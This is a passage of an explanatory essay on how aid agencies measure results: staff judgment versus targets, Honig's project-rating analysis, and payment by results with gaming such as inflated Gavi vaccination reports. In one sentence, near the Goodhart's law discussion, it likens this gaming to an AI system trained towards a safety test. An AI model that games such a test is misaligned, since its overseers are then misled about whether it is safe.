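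The choice of result can also obscure what other people contribute or need. In 2011 DFID announced that it would secure schooling for 11 million children at 2.5% of the British cost. Eyben objected that this left out everyone else who helped to get the children into school, including their own governments. In its next annual report, DFID wrote of "supporting" children to go to primary school. Ola Abu Al Ghaib, who chaired a network of disabled women's groups, wanted money to give members time to build the confidence they thought they needed before lobbying governments. A United Nations agency supported women's rights in principle, but its terms did not allow for this. It insisted that the network become a national coalition and deliver a measurable change in policy within two years.

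### What practitioners reported

Eyben and Irene Guijt launched the Big Push Forward in April 2011 to get people to discuss the results agenda openly, and Chris Roche and two others joined them as organisers a few months later. They ran a blog, held workshops in several countries, conducted an online survey and organised a conference in April 2013 at which practitioners presented their own cases. Eyben and Guijt write in their introduction to the 2015 book that followed that people feared for their jobs or for the reputation of aid. The conference therefore had strict rules against identifying speakers. Some people still would not present a case, and others would not let theirs appear in the book.

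This fear probably kept some bad experiences out of the record, but other gaps could bias it in the opposite direction. About 150 staff of development agencies chose to answer the survey, and people with a grievance may have been keener to respond. Few came from recipient governments or local charities. The organisers also could not pay for travel, so organisations in countries that receive aid contributed little to the conference.

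The answers depended heavily on people's jobs. Monitoring and evaluation staff were more positive than those who ran programmes, and senior staff were more positive than middle managers and technical advisers. Academics and consultants were the most negative, and Eyben and Guijt note that the organisers belonged to this group. The organisers had set out to push back against the results agenda, but concluded that it was not necessarily harmful and could improve design, learning and accountability.

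Eyben also reports that staff of Australian charities, at a 2013 conference in Melbourne, said the emphasis on results had brought more time and money for monitoring, made aims clearer and helped them win public support. Many also said that it left less room for learning and for valuable unplanned effects. According to Eyben, women's rights organisations in Bangladesh and Ghana found that donors' demands for better management and reporting had strengthened them, especially where the donor was a long-term partner they trusted. When funding was short-term and donors were distant, the same tools discouraged them from attempting larger social changes. So the effect of a reporting form seems to depend a good deal on who sends it and what happens to a grantee who gives an unwelcome answer.

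DFID's July 2013 survey of its own staff had a more representative sample, because 446 of the 552 people invited replied. Of these, 87% agreed that evidence was important for their work, and nearly half believed that spending more time on it had helped DFID to reduce poverty. But staff can value evidence without valuing reporting forms, and they were answering their employer.

### The exchange with DFID

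In January 2013 the two sides argued on an Oxfam blog. Eyben and Roche (2013), in *The political implications of evidence-based approaches*, claimed that such approaches build an "anti-politics firewall". They wrote that donors present aid as a tested technical treatment and can come to see poor people as subjects who need treating rather than as citizens with a political voice. In their view, this stops discussion of why those people are poor and who benefits from their poverty.

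DFID's chief scientific adviser, Chris Whitty, and its chief economist, Stefan Dercon, replied the next day in *The evidence debate continues* (Whitty and Dercon 2013). Brendan Whitty, who later studied DFID with Valters, is a different person and was one of the Big Push Forward's organisers. Whitty and Dercon compare aid to medicine, where older doctors used to insist that every patient was unique. As tested treatments replaced expert opinion, they write, the likelihood of dying from a heart attack fell by 40% in ten years. They argue that in every field where people have rigorously tested experts' solutions, many have failed. Much of aid has not been tested this way, so nobody knows which parts are pointless, and every pointless project uses money that could have helped someone.

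Whitty and Dercon also deny that one must choose between evidence and politics. They argue that rigorous evidence need not come from randomised trials, and that researchers can study power rigorously too. Studies of rural India, for example, had found that reserving leadership posts for women brought benefits, which surprised many people. Police corruption, violence against women, bridges and rinderpest (a cattle disease that vets have eradicated) all have social dimensions, they say, but people have spent decades systematically testing solutions only for bridges and rinderpest.

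This is a good reply to Natsios as well. If governance is hard to measure partly because few people have tried, exempting it from measurement could keep it that way. Eyben and Roche (2013) gave a different explanation in their rejoinder, *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)*. They argued that building a bridge is complicated, but police corruption is complex because it involves many people who do not agree on the problem or follow a routine. A solution that worked once may not work again. Both explanations could be partly right, and the only way to find out how much testing can achieve in such fields is to try it.

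Some of the disagreement came from using "evidence" to mean two things. The summary of the Big Push Forward's conference report, *The politics of evidence* (2020), distinguishes evidence of what works from evidence about performance. A trial that compares reading in districts with and without the new lessons gives the first kind, and a report that the project has trained 1,000 teachers gives the second. Whitty and Dercon defended research into what works, while many of the practitioners' complaints were about performance reports. Someone could agree with everything Whitty and Dercon wrote and still think Eyben's invented number was useless. Whitty and Dercon want researchers to tell decision-makers plainly when evidence is weak or missing, and the funder's form gave Eyben no way to do that. But they were replying to Eyben and Roche, who had opened the exchange by attacking trials.

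Eyben and Roche made their best point when they asked whether DFID was studying how its own demands for results changed the behaviour of its staff and partners, as British police had recently used ethnographers to study theirs. Whitty and Dercon chose not to write a second reply. Duncan Green, who ran the blog, concluded in Oxfam's *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate?* that Whitty and Dercon had never fully addressed how power affects people's use of evidence.

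### Officials who cope

*Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?* (Alexius and Vähämäki, 2024), a later Swedish study, did look at how officials behave under these demands. It analysed hundreds of documents and about 80 interviews with people in government agencies, companies, charities and universities, all working on aid projects that Swedish taxpayers at least partly funded. Alexius and Vähämäki expected to find obsessive measurement disorder, and were pleasantly surprised to find more of what they call pragmatic bureaucracy.

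Pragmatic bureaucrats follow rules that make sense and apply the rest flexibly. They try to avoid both obsessive measurement and the corruption and favouritism that can follow when nobody checks anything. For example, a manager might report every figure a donor asks for but refuse to redesign the project around those figures. This middle ground takes professional judgment, and Alexius and Vähämäki found that most of the officials aimed for it.

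Their account also suggests when control does harm. People tend to plan and measure most where they are least certain what will happen, which is also where the figures are least reliable. Managers often have to report results before any have had time to appear, so they report an approximation. Debates about what should count as a result then lead to requests for more numbers, and often to more confusion. Alexius and Vähämäki also warn that an aid organisation under pressure from the media or an outside auditor may try to control others in turn. Most of the officials still found the reporting important, but more because it made their work look legitimate and gave them hope than because it confirmed what a project had achieved.

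These findings count against the idea that demands for measurement usually make officials obsessive. They are weaker evidence about Natsios's main worry, that overseers change what an agency funds. People who work on existing projects can explain how they cope, but the study has no interviews about the scholarships an agency never awarded. Officials may also describe themselves as more sensible than they are. Dan Honig's data on the success of aid projects test more directly whether control from above hurts performance.

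Eyben had noticed similar behaviour and judged it more harshly. Programme officers in the middle of the aid system tried to shield their partners from reporting demands, and some people followed their own judgment while submitting the reports the system required. Eyben quotes Rosario León, who worked between a consortium of grassroots groups and a government donor. León could speak openly to some of the donor's staff, but at other times had to hide the consortium's true aims and make sure it delivered the outputs in the logframe.

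Coping this way may save a good project, but it leaves the overseers misinformed. They read that the logframe's outputs are on track, conclude that the form works and send it to the next project. Coping also depends on staff with the experience and confidence to bend a rule. Pasanen suggests that agencies and donors talk honestly about which figures anyone needs, and delete the rest. In the district, knowing how many manuals the project had printed wouldn't change what anyone does, but the results of the classroom visits could persuade the donor to pay for more coaches.

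## Staff judgment or measured targets

Many of the officials who coped with reporting demands were following their own judgment, but often had to do so quietly. Dan Honig, a political scientist, has studied what happens when aid agencies openly let field staff follow their own judgment.

Honig (2020), in *Actually Navigating by Judgment*, defines navigation by judgment as managing an organisation so that field staff's judgment drives projects, instead of central control or targets set in advance. It differs from adaptive management, which means changing a project as people learn what works. If headquarters revised the invented reading project's targets every three months, using figures from the classroom visits, the project would be adaptive but headquarters would still be steering it. If a field officer was free to change the plan but decided to keep it after assessing the situation, the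 officer would be navigating by judgment without adapting the project.

Staff who navigate by judgment still have to answer for what they do. Honig and the economist Lant Pritchett contrast "accounting-based" accountability, in which people report figures, with a kind in which they explain and defend their decisions. *The Power of Letting Go* (Honig 2019) describes how Ruth Levine supervised grant-makers at the Hewlett Foundation. Levine asked whether the officer had thought well about a grant's risks and possibilities, not whether she herself would have made the same grant. She considered scores from a survey of grantees but did not treat them as decisive. This kind of accountability requires a supervisor who knows enough to recognise a bad explanation, since a failing contractor can write a persuasive one.

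### When judgment should do better

Honig starts from a trade-off that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described in 1997. A manager who keeps tight control prevents some bad decisions but gives staff less reason to find things out, because they cannot act on what they learn. Much of what they could learn is "soft information", which a skilled observer can use but cannot prove to someone at headquarters.

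Honig (2014), in *Navigation by Judgment*, gives an example from Liberia. In 2006 the health minister wanted help setting up an office to manage the ministry's money. USAID at first declined, but DFID agreed. DFID's staff in Liberia could see that the wrong people were running the new office before there were any figures to judge it by, and they arranged for others to replace them. By 2014 the office was thriving.

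In an interview for *Why we should trust the implementers, not head office* (Chadwick, 2018), Honig described the opposite case in East Timor. A project trained government advisers to help farmers, but almost all the advisers used their new skills to get jobs outside the public sector. The project's consultants knew this. But to change the project, they would have had to tell headquarters that its model was failing, which would not have helped anyone's career. They stopped paying attention to what happened after the training, and apparently put less effort into the training too.

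Honig's 2018 book, as quoted by Green (2018) in *Book Review*, calls judgment "a second-best strategy", worth using when it does less harm than control. Honig expects judgment to be the less harmful option more often where events are unpredictable and where outsiders cannot easily verify success, but does not claim that field staff are usually right.

A hypothetical example illustrates why unpredictability matters. Suppose headquarters' plan is right in 90% of stable districts, but in only 50% of districts where officials, budgets and security keep changing. A field officer who is free to choose is right 75% of the time in both. Following the plan is then better by 15 percentage points in the stable districts, but relying on the officer's judgment is better by 25 points in the unstable ones, because the plan is right less often there.

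Verifiability matters because a target does little harm if it measures what the agency wants. Vaccinations are easy to count, but there is no equally good measure of whether courts have improved.

Agencies may favour control even where it does more harm, because that harm is harder to see. Headquarters finds out when a field officer makes a bad decision, and adds a rule, but it has nothing to investigate when a rule stops an officer from doing something useful. Honig also thinks, as Natsios does, that agencies with hostile overseers collect numbers partly to defend themselves.

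### The project ratings

To test the argument, Honig collected the ratings of more than 14,000 aid projects from nine agencies, covering 180 countries and 40 years. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2019) runs its main regression on 9,312 of these projects, from 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The regression requires three measurements.

The first is success, measured by the overall rating that agencies or their evaluators give each finished project. Honig converts these ratings to a scale from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory), and the average is 4.3.

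The second is how unpredictable the country is, which Honig measures with the State Fragility Index. The index runs from 0 to 25 and combines measures of security, government, the economy and social conditions. In 2014 Armenia scored 7 and Nigeria scored 17.

The third is the agency's autonomy, scored from 0 to 1. Honig averages five indicators from surveys of donors' behaviour in 2005, 2007 and 2010. Two concern an agency's political security: whether its aid comes without a requirement to buy the donor country's goods, and whether it pays out what it forecast. The other three concern its willingness to give up control: whether it manages money through the recipient government's systems, buys goods through them, and avoids setting up separate units to run its projects. Among the nine agencies, the European Commission scores lowest, at 0.56, and DFID highest, at 0.80.

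In its simplest form, the estimated equation is

rating = agency's constant − 0.170 × fragility + 0.205 × fragility × autonomy.

The last term tests Honig's claim, because its coefficient would be about zero if autonomy made no difference to how agencies cope with fragile countries. The coefficient is positive, so ratings fall less steeply with fragility at more autonomous agencies. Each extra point of fragility lowers the predicted rating by 0.170 − 0.205 × 0.56, or about 0.055, for the Commission and by about 0.006 for DFID. Between a country like Armenia and one like Nigeria, the predicted rating falls by 0.55 at the Commission and by 0.06 at DFID. This is equivalent to about one in two Commission projects dropping one grade, compared with one in 17 DFID projects.

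The same equation predicts a fall of 0.45 for the World Bank and 0.33 for the Asian Development Bank, which are the two extremes. The difference of 0.12 equals one grade on about one project in eight.

The pattern also appears when Honig compares projects in the same country at different times, or in the same sector. When he makes both comparisons at once, the coefficient on the last term falls by about half and becomes less certain. In the 2014 version of the study, the effect was concentrated in work that outsiders find hard to verify, such as building up organisations, and did not appear in road building.

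### What the ratings cannot settle

The regression does not show that autonomous agencies run better projects. One agency may give a 4 to a project that another would give a 5, so Honig gives each agency its own constant and compares each project only with others from the same agency. DFID's ratings could hold up in fragile countries because its projects there are unusually good, or because its projects in stable countries are unusually poor.

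The agencies also supply the ratings. An agency that is generous everywhere does not distort the comparison, because its constant absorbs the generosity. But the same pattern could also appear if agencies that trust their staff let them rate their own work, and those staff are most generous in fragile countries, where nobody can check. Honig adjusted for whether project staff, the agency's evaluation office or an outside evaluator gave the rating, and the result hardly changed.

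Honig also rated about a dozen World Bank projects from their archived papers without knowing the official scores, and his ratings were all within one point of them. This suggests that the scores can reliably separate a 2 from a 5, but one point is nearly twice the largest effect in the study. The bias could also run the other way. If tightly controlled agencies report a full training register as a success, their ratings in fragile countries are too high, and the true effect is larger than the estimate.

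The autonomy score is a more serious problem, because it does not directly measure how much freedom field staff have. Honig infers that freedom from how an agency treats its budget and recipient governments. As a check, Honig asked 28 people who dealt with several donors, many of them in recipient governments, how far each agency's country office could make important decisions. Their answers largely agreed with the scores and gave similar results. Still, a single score covers a whole agency for two decades. DFID comes second of the 33 donors Honig scored, although its ministers were pushing a results agenda for part of that time. Green remarks that some DFID staff may be surprised to hear the agency described as politically secure.

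Above all, the study has thousands of projects but only nine agencies, each with one autonomy score, and Germany's two agencies share the same score. Honig's appendix gives a separate estimate for each agency, which shows where the result comes from. In the table, "fall" means the drop in an agency's ratings over ten points of fragility, as a share of one standard deviation (the usual spread) of that agency's own ratings.

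| Agency | Projects | Autonomy | Fall in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 586 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund | 538 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| World Bank | 3,531 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| GIZ (Germany, successor to GTZ) | 108 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| KfW (Germany) | 1,052 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| JICA (Japan) | 672 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 999 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 31 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
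| DFID | 1,795 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The falls in the last column shrink only loosely down the table, not steadily as they would if autonomy protected projects in a regular way. The Commission has the least autonomy but one of the smaller falls. The Asian Development Bank has the largest fall, well above the World Bank's, although the equation predicts a larger fall for the World Bank. Counting each agency equally, the correlation between autonomy and the size of the fall is about −0.4. Without DFID it is about +0.1, which is effectively no pattern for eight agencies.

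This is a rough calculation that ignores differences between countries and sectors, so it does not refute the regression. Honig's own test with one figure per agency found the expected relationship, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of the evidence seems to depend on DFID doing unusually well in fragile countries. Autonomy may be the reason, but DFID may also have hired better people or known its countries better, and nine agencies are too few to separate these explanations.

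Two other worries look less serious. One is that more autonomous agencies might have chosen easier work in fragile countries, but Honig found no sign that they were more or less likely to take on projects there. The other is that the sample leaves out the ten least autonomous of the donors Honig rated, including the United States, which scored 0.36. Honig thinks this mainly makes an effect harder to detect, but it also means the regression contains no evidence about USAID, the agency that critics of measurement discuss most.

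Some support comes from a study by Aghion and several colleagues of private firms in 11 rich countries during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. According to Honig, it found that in the industries the crisis hit hardest, firms that left more decisions to local plant managers did better than centralised ones. Firms can't grade their own profits as freely as aid agencies grade their projects, so this result avoids one of the main weaknesses of the aid data. But head office can verify a plant manager's results much more easily than a court reformer's.

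### Two pairs of projects in South Africa

Honig compared USAID and DFID directly, using four pairs of projects in Liberia and South Africa. In each pair, the agencies had similar aims but managed the work differently. Honig concluded that the project with more room for staff judgment did better in three of the four pairs.

The exception was a programme in South Africa to stop pregnant women passing HIV to their babies. USAID, with money from PEPFAR, supplied antiretroviral drugs. Its staff counted everything, and it rewarded people for getting the drugs to women during pregnancy and teaching the women how to take them. Honig told Chadwick that the numbers kept everyone focused on what they had to deliver and let donors hold the government to account. DFID's more open-ended approach in the same setting failed because it didn't focus on delivering a simple output, according to Devpolicy's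 *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of Honig's book.

As with iodine, the staff counted something close to the benefit, because a woman who takes the drugs is much less likely to infect her baby. A field officer's judgment about local politics could add little. The choice of indicator still matters, though. PEPFAR, for example, counted patients who never came back to the clinic.

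The other South African pair aimed to improve how municipalities managed their money and delivered services. The two projects were about the same size, and contractors carried out both. USAID's ran from 2004 to 2010 and DFID's from 2003 to 2009.

USAID's contractors sent trainers to a municipality for a day or two to teach a topic such as debt management. The official measure of success was that all the relevant staff had received training, so the trainers counted the people in the room. Honig later obtained the project's records through a freedom of information request and found attendance lists, expense reports and training materials, but nothing to show whether anyone had learned anything.

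DFID's contractors sent advisers to live in municipalities for a year or more. Each adviser assessed the situation, wrote a work plan and reported on progress against it. Honig admits that this is rather like letting students write, sit and mark their own exam.

USAID's project met its targets, but its own staff told Honig that it had achieved little. One trainer explained that municipal staff would say they had other priorities, and a visiting trainer had no authority over them. One municipality had received training and later an adviser from USAID, but a long-serving manager there could not remember USAID at all. Some municipalities gained little from their DFID adviser, while others changed how they worked, and the national government modelled its own support programme on DFID's project.

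USAID's project looked better on paper because it had delivered the training it promised, while DFID's evaluators had to explain why some municipalities had not improved. USAID's project was a second phase, and the first had used much the same method. An agency is more likely to fund a failed method again if its records cannot show that the method failed.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the two agencies gave the municipalities different things. An adviser who stays for a year may be more useful than a trainer who stays for a day, however much freedom either has. USAID did later place some advisers in municipalities, partly because South African officials could see that DFID's project was going better. These advisers had to report things that outsiders could verify, such as meetings held and guidelines drafted, and could make less use of what they learned locally. That suggests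 freedom mattered too, but USAID's advisers stayed only briefly, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of freedom. Honig could reply that USAID chose short courses because it needed countable results. In Honig's account, USAID had considered resident advisers and rejected them partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently.

The interviews may also be biased towards staff judgment. Honig warned in 2014 that aid workers tell many stories about rules that got in their way and few about rules that stopped them from making a mistake.

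A single score for an agency can hide differences in how its offices work, as one of the Liberian projects shows. The project was run by a small USAID office with unusually flexible rules, whose staff shared a workplace with the contractor's team and made decisions with them. They filled in all the official reports, but treated them as something of an afterthought. Several people called it the project they were proudest of. It was also the only one of the eight projects in which anyone told Honig about corruption. A member of staff had asked suppliers for bribes, and reportedly stopped after local colleagues confronted them. Honig takes this as evidence that teams built on trust can police themselves, since only colleagues were likely to hear about such a small fraud. But the same loose rules could also have made the fraud easier to commit.

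### Why agencies agreed but changed little

After publishing the book in 2018, Honig spent about a year presenting it to aid agencies, expecting to have to persuade people that there was a problem. In the 2020 paper, Honig reports that most of them already agreed, including many senior managers who set the targets. People who dislike targets were probably more likely to come to the talks. But in a 2013 OECD survey, 24 of 27 agencies said they often or always had difficulty using information about results to hold anyone to account.

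One of the World Bank's executive directors knew that setting targets did not produce the desired results, but saw no other way to steer the organisation. Honig also cites Emily Springer's research on advisers who worked on women's issues in an aid programme. The advisers promoted indicators even though they thought these drew attention away from important work, because other people trusted numbers and the work needed funding.

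DFID had gone further than most. Its Smart Rules of 2014 cut back its procedures and told staff to use their judgment and adapt to events. Honig spoke with between 20 and 50 people and concluded that staff had made modest use of this freedom at best. The rules gave each project a "senior responsible owner" (SRO), and by 2019 they contained the phrase "SRO must" 64 times. The owner had to update the financial forecasts every month, keep the logframe current, have the project's furniture and equipment physically checked every year, and make sure the British aid logo appeared where it should. So the person free to depart from the plan would also take the blame if something went wrong. Britain's aid watchdog had warned of this when the rules were new.

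Permission to use judgment has little effect if using it is risky. In the invented district, suppose a field officer may move money from training to coaching without asking. The officer gets a line of praise in the annual review if the coaching works, but has to explain to auditors why 200 teachers missed the course if it fails. A cautious officer will train the 200 teachers, and headquarters may conclude that its staff never wanted more freedom. Honig saw a similar problem at Sida, where the formal rules allow considerable judgment but the systems for promotion and purchasing may discourage it.

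Honig also suspects that many people in aid agencies share these doubts but don't propose a change because each assumes that colleagues believe in the targets. Those who do act may choose a method that cannot work. One head of department, convinced by Honig's argument, asked staff to draft an order telling people in the field to use their judgment more. As far as Honig knows, the department never issued it, and Honig doubts it would have achieved anything.

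Green had criticised the book for not explaining how an agency under political attack could loosen its controls. The 2020 paper offers more practical suggestions. Agencies could put people who deliver vaccines and people who reform health ministries in separate teams with different reporting rules, because it is hard for one person to keep switching between them. They could let their staff talk informally to legislators' staff, who often allow more than the agency assumes. They could also let staff use more judgment in randomly chosen countries or projects, and compare these with the rest. Such a trial would answer the objection that DFID differed from other agencies in many ways, provided someone other than the project's own staff judged the results.

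Honig would loosen control only in some cases. When a result is verifiable, within the recipient's control and hard to manipulate, Honig thinks donors should go beyond setting targets and pay for the result directly. Honig advises against paying for the closest measurable substitute when a result does not meet those conditions.

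## Paying for results, and gaming the measure

Under payment by results, a donor pays out aid according to the recipient's performance on a measure they agreed beforehand. The recipient can be a government, a charity, a firm, a clinic or a single nurse. By contrast, a contractor who misses a logframe target has usually already received the money for salaries and halls. Donors had long attached conditions to aid, often in return for promises of reform. *Payment By Results In Development Aid* (Clist, 2016) explains that under payment by results, the amount depends instead on results already achieved.

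Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff proposed the most ambitious version, called Cash on Delivery, at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. Perakis and Savedoff (2015) list its main features in *Does Results-Based Aid Change Anything?* The donor pays a fixed sum for each unit of progress on an outcome, such as each extra child who finishes primary school, but doesn't choose the method or track the spending. A third party checks the results, and both sides publish the contract and the figures.

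In the invented district, the donor could pay the education ministry for each extra third-grade pupil who can read. The ministry could then switch from training to coaching, or buy glasses, without asking anyone. This would seem to solve the lock-frame problem and let local staff use their judgment, while headquarters would still have a number to show its overseers.

Britain took up the idea most eagerly. Clist (2018), in *Payment by results in international development*, counts 19 DFID programmes that used it by 2016, worth £2.2 billion in total, with about 30% of the money tied to results. DFID also reported that 71% of its contracts included some performance incentive, but Perakis and Savedoff think this definition covered very ordinary contracts, such as those that pay for a research report when it arrives on time.

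### A model of the incentive

The simplest payment rule is

pay = rate × measure.

A recipient can raise the measure through real work or through distortion, which raises the measure without bringing the goal any closer. A recipient who wants the money will do whichever is easier.

Suppose the donor pays the district's contractor for each teacher who carries out at least four of the five lesson steps during a classroom visit. The contractor has 1,000 days of trainers' time. Four days of coaching change how a teacher teaches every day, while one day is enough to rehearse a single show lesson. If the visitors announce their visits, a rehearsed teacher passes as easily as a coached one, so

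measure = (days of coaching ÷ 4) + days of rehearsal.

Most trainers would rather not stage lessons. Suppose they would have to earn an extra $90 for each day of rehearsal to make up for disliking it.

| Rate per teacher | Value of a day's coaching | Value of a day's rehearsal | Contractor's choice | Teachers who pass | Teachers who use the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25 | $100 − $90 = $10 | Coaching | 250 | 250 |
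| $150 | $37.50 | $150 − $90 = $60 | Rehearsal | 1,000 | 0 |

When the donor raises the rate by half, the measured result quadruples and the number of teachers who use the methods falls to zero. The contractor switches from coaching teachers to rehearsing them at a rate of $120, where a day of either is worth $30. The switch is abrupt only because every teacher takes the same time to coach. If some learned faster, the contractor would coach those and rehearse the rest.

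Unannounced visits can make rehearsal less effective than coaching. If a rehearsed teacher gives the show lesson on only one day in five, 1,000 days of rehearsal produce about 200 passes, compared with 250 from coaching. Coaching is then the better choice at any payment rate, and the donor can safely pay more. So a donor should improve the measure before raising the payment.

Economists call the general version the multitask model, after a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Clist applies it to a donor who wants children to learn and pays for each child who completes school. Completion may have correlated with learning in the past, because good lessons encourage children to stay. But once completion earns money, a government may find it cheaper to stop children from leaving than to improve the lessons, and the correlation can disappear. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which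 holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The same problem arises when developers train an AI system towards a safety test.

### Neglect, easy cases and false reports

Recipients who are paid according to a measure can raise it without doing what the donor hoped in at least three ways: they can neglect work that earns no payment, choose the easiest cases, or report results that did not happen.

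Logframes already encourage tunnel vision, and payment adds a financial reason to neglect whatever is unpaid. Clist describes a randomised trial in China in which some schools earned money for reducing anaemia, while others received information and a fixed grant. Anaemia fell in both groups, but healthy children in the schools paid for results had lower test scores, possibly because school meals took up teaching time. Recipients can also neglect the future. In an Indonesian trial, neighbourhoods that earned money for health and education results did better on some indicators after 18 months than those with fixed grants, but the advantage had disappeared by 30 months.

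Choosing easy cases is often called cherry picking. Suppose the donor pays the district's schools $100 for each child who learns to read. Teaching a child who can nearly read costs a school $40, and teaching one who doesn't know the letters costs $160. The school gains $60 on the first child and loses $60 on the second, so it has a reason not to teach the second. Paying more for harder cases can help. A British-funded employment scheme in Nepal paid training providers more when disadvantaged trainees found work, and its evaluators saw no obvious cherry picking.

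False reports include invented numbers and results that people stage so they will be counted. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its secretaries by the keystroke, and stopped when it found them tapping a single key through their lunch break. An auditor can catch such false reports, but auditing the paid figure does nothing about neglect or cherry picking, because in those cases the figure is true.

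### Vaccinations in reports and in surveys

The best data on false reporting come from vaccination. In 2000 Gavi, an alliance of governments, United Nations agencies, foundations and vaccine makers, began a scheme for countries with an average income below $1,000 a year. Gavi gave each country some money at the start and later paid $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments supplied the numbers from their own administrative records. Outside evaluators audited each country's reporting system once, before the country could receive performance payments.

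*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official figures with household surveys. By 2006, 51 countries in Gavi's scheme had reported immunising 13.9 million additional children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million, but would have owed about $150 million based on the survey figures.

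According to *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a University of Washington press release on the study, 39 countries overstated their gains, six of them about fourfold, and eight understated them. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100% in official figures but closer to 50% in surveys.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the payments caused false reporting. Gavi replied that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they rely on mothers to remember each dose. But mothers also forgot doses before the scheme, and Lim and colleagues found that the gap widened when countries joined, after adjusting for fixed differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them.

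Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found stronger evidence by also looking at measles vaccination, for which countries received no such payment. The gap between official reports and surveys rose significantly in 2000 for the vaccine that earned payments, but did not change significantly for measles. If something else had damaged record-keeping in general at about the same time, it would probably have affected both.

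The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* estimates the effect at a 5% overstatement of coverage across 41 African countries. That looks small, but it can be expensive when a donor pays only for gains. If true coverage rises from 60% to 65% and the country reports 68%, its coverage figure is about 5% too high, but its reported gain is 8 points instead of 5, so the donor pays 60% too much.

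Gavi's own investigation found possible overpayments in only eight countries, worth $30 million to $40 million. It compared the countries' reports with estimates by the World Health Organization and UNICEF. Those estimates rely partly on the same reports, so the comparison was a weaker check than a survey.

It is harder to say who misreported, or whether they meant to. Stephen Lim suggested that clinics may have kept poor records or health workers may have felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. Sandefur and Glassman describe two cases in which whoever supplied the count gained by raising it. They see the vaccination figures as governments misreporting to donors. In education, they found that governments were themselves misled. When African countries replaced school fees with a government grant per pupil, the gap between official and surveyed enrolment grew by about 10 percentage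 points.

Gavi suspended the payments after the 2008 study and later replaced the scheme. Nobody had found that governments misused the money. The over-reporting also does not show that the scheme failed. Gavi paid about $39 for each additional vaccinated child in the surveys, almost twice the agreed price, but that might still have been good value if the payments had caused the extra vaccinations.

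It is doubtful whether they did. A 2015 study by Dykstra and colleagues used the $1,000 limit to compare countries just poor enough to qualify with countries just too rich. It found no reliable effect on vaccination, though as Clist points out, this is weak evidence about countries far from the limit. Two later studies were more favourable, but they looked at Gavi's support as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the $20 payments. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (2019) estimates that the support raised coverage of this vaccine by 12 percentage points, and Shastry and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, find an average gain of 3 points for each vaccine that Gavi supported.

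### How common was gaming elsewhere?

In 2013 Perakis and Savedoff searched for schemes in which a donor paid a government for outcomes, or for something close to them. They had heard there were many, but found only six that clearly qualified, and studied four. They concluded that the harms critics feared, such as corruption, distorted policies, short-term thinking and high extra costs, had not occurred.

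This is reassuring about those four schemes but is a weak test of the incentive model. In all four, the payments were small compared with the government's own budget, so officials had little reason to distort anything. The scheme with the most money, Norway's pledge of $1 billion to Brazil's Amazon Fund, paid $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that Brazil avoided emitting by slowing deforestation. It measured deforestation from satellite images, which are hard to fake and anyone could inspect. Perakis and Savedoff treat overpayments by Gavi, another of the four, as a failure of measurement, separate from corruption. Savedoff had also helped to invent Cash on Delivery.

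Clist's 2018 review of eight schemes that DFID funded wholly or partly again found little clear evidence of gaming outside Gavi. Bad measures were a more common problem, and they could lead DFID to pay for unproven gains without anyone cheating. In Ethiopia, DFID paid the government for each additional pupil who passed a national exam, hoping to raise standards. But the exam was graded on a curve, so a roughly fixed share of pupils should have passed however much they knew. The pass rate rose anyway, apparently because the exam agency had changed its statistical method, and DFID paid for the increase. In Rwanda, it paid for gains in teachers' English between two tests that were not comparable.

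*Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra 2023) is a broader review of 48 sources, chosen from 867 search results, and its findings are less reassuring. Few of the studies checked for gaming or used independently verified data, and those that didn't check for gaming are not evidence that it was absent. Studies that reported on unintended effects often found some, and schemes that did not specifically target poor people often made access less equal through cherry picking. Such effects may be less common than these studies suggest, because researchers who find none may not report that.

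### Did the results improve?

The most favourable review is DFID's *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms in developing countries*, which Maren Duvendack of the University of East Anglia led in 2017. Most of its 100 quantitative studies, 71 of which were on health, found a statistically significant improvement in the result the donor was paying for. The more rigorous studies were about as favourable as the weaker ones. Duvendack warns that publication bias may partly explain the favourable results, because journals publish positive findings more readily.

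The incentive model predicts that the paid measure will improve whether the recipient works harder or distorts the figures. In the district, a jump from 250 passes to 1,000 would count as a large and significant success either way. About 60% of the health evidence also used output measures, which may not closely reflect anyone's health.

Clist's eight schemes show how much depends on what evaluators compare.

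| Scheme | What the donor paid for | What evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| Gavi, many countries | Additional children vaccinated | Coverage rose, but much of the reported gain was over-reporting |
| World Bank health trust fund, many countries | Mostly numbers of procedures | Mixed results in the first seven evaluations |
| Reproductive health, Pakistan | Three measures of services delivered | On most indicators, no better than control areas, or worse |
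| Health care, northern Uganda | Scores for clinical performance | 50% of available points, against 20% in a region with ordinary funding |
| Girls' Education Challenge, 18 countries | Test scores and attendance | More attention to learning, but little innovation |
| Secondary education, Ethiopia | Pupils who sat and passed exams | No improvement that evaluators could credit to the payments |
| Education, Rwanda | Pupils who sat exams; teachers' English | No consistent effect on completion |
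| Employment Fund, Nepal | Trainees in work after three and six months | Non-farm employment up 15 to 16 points compared with no scheme |

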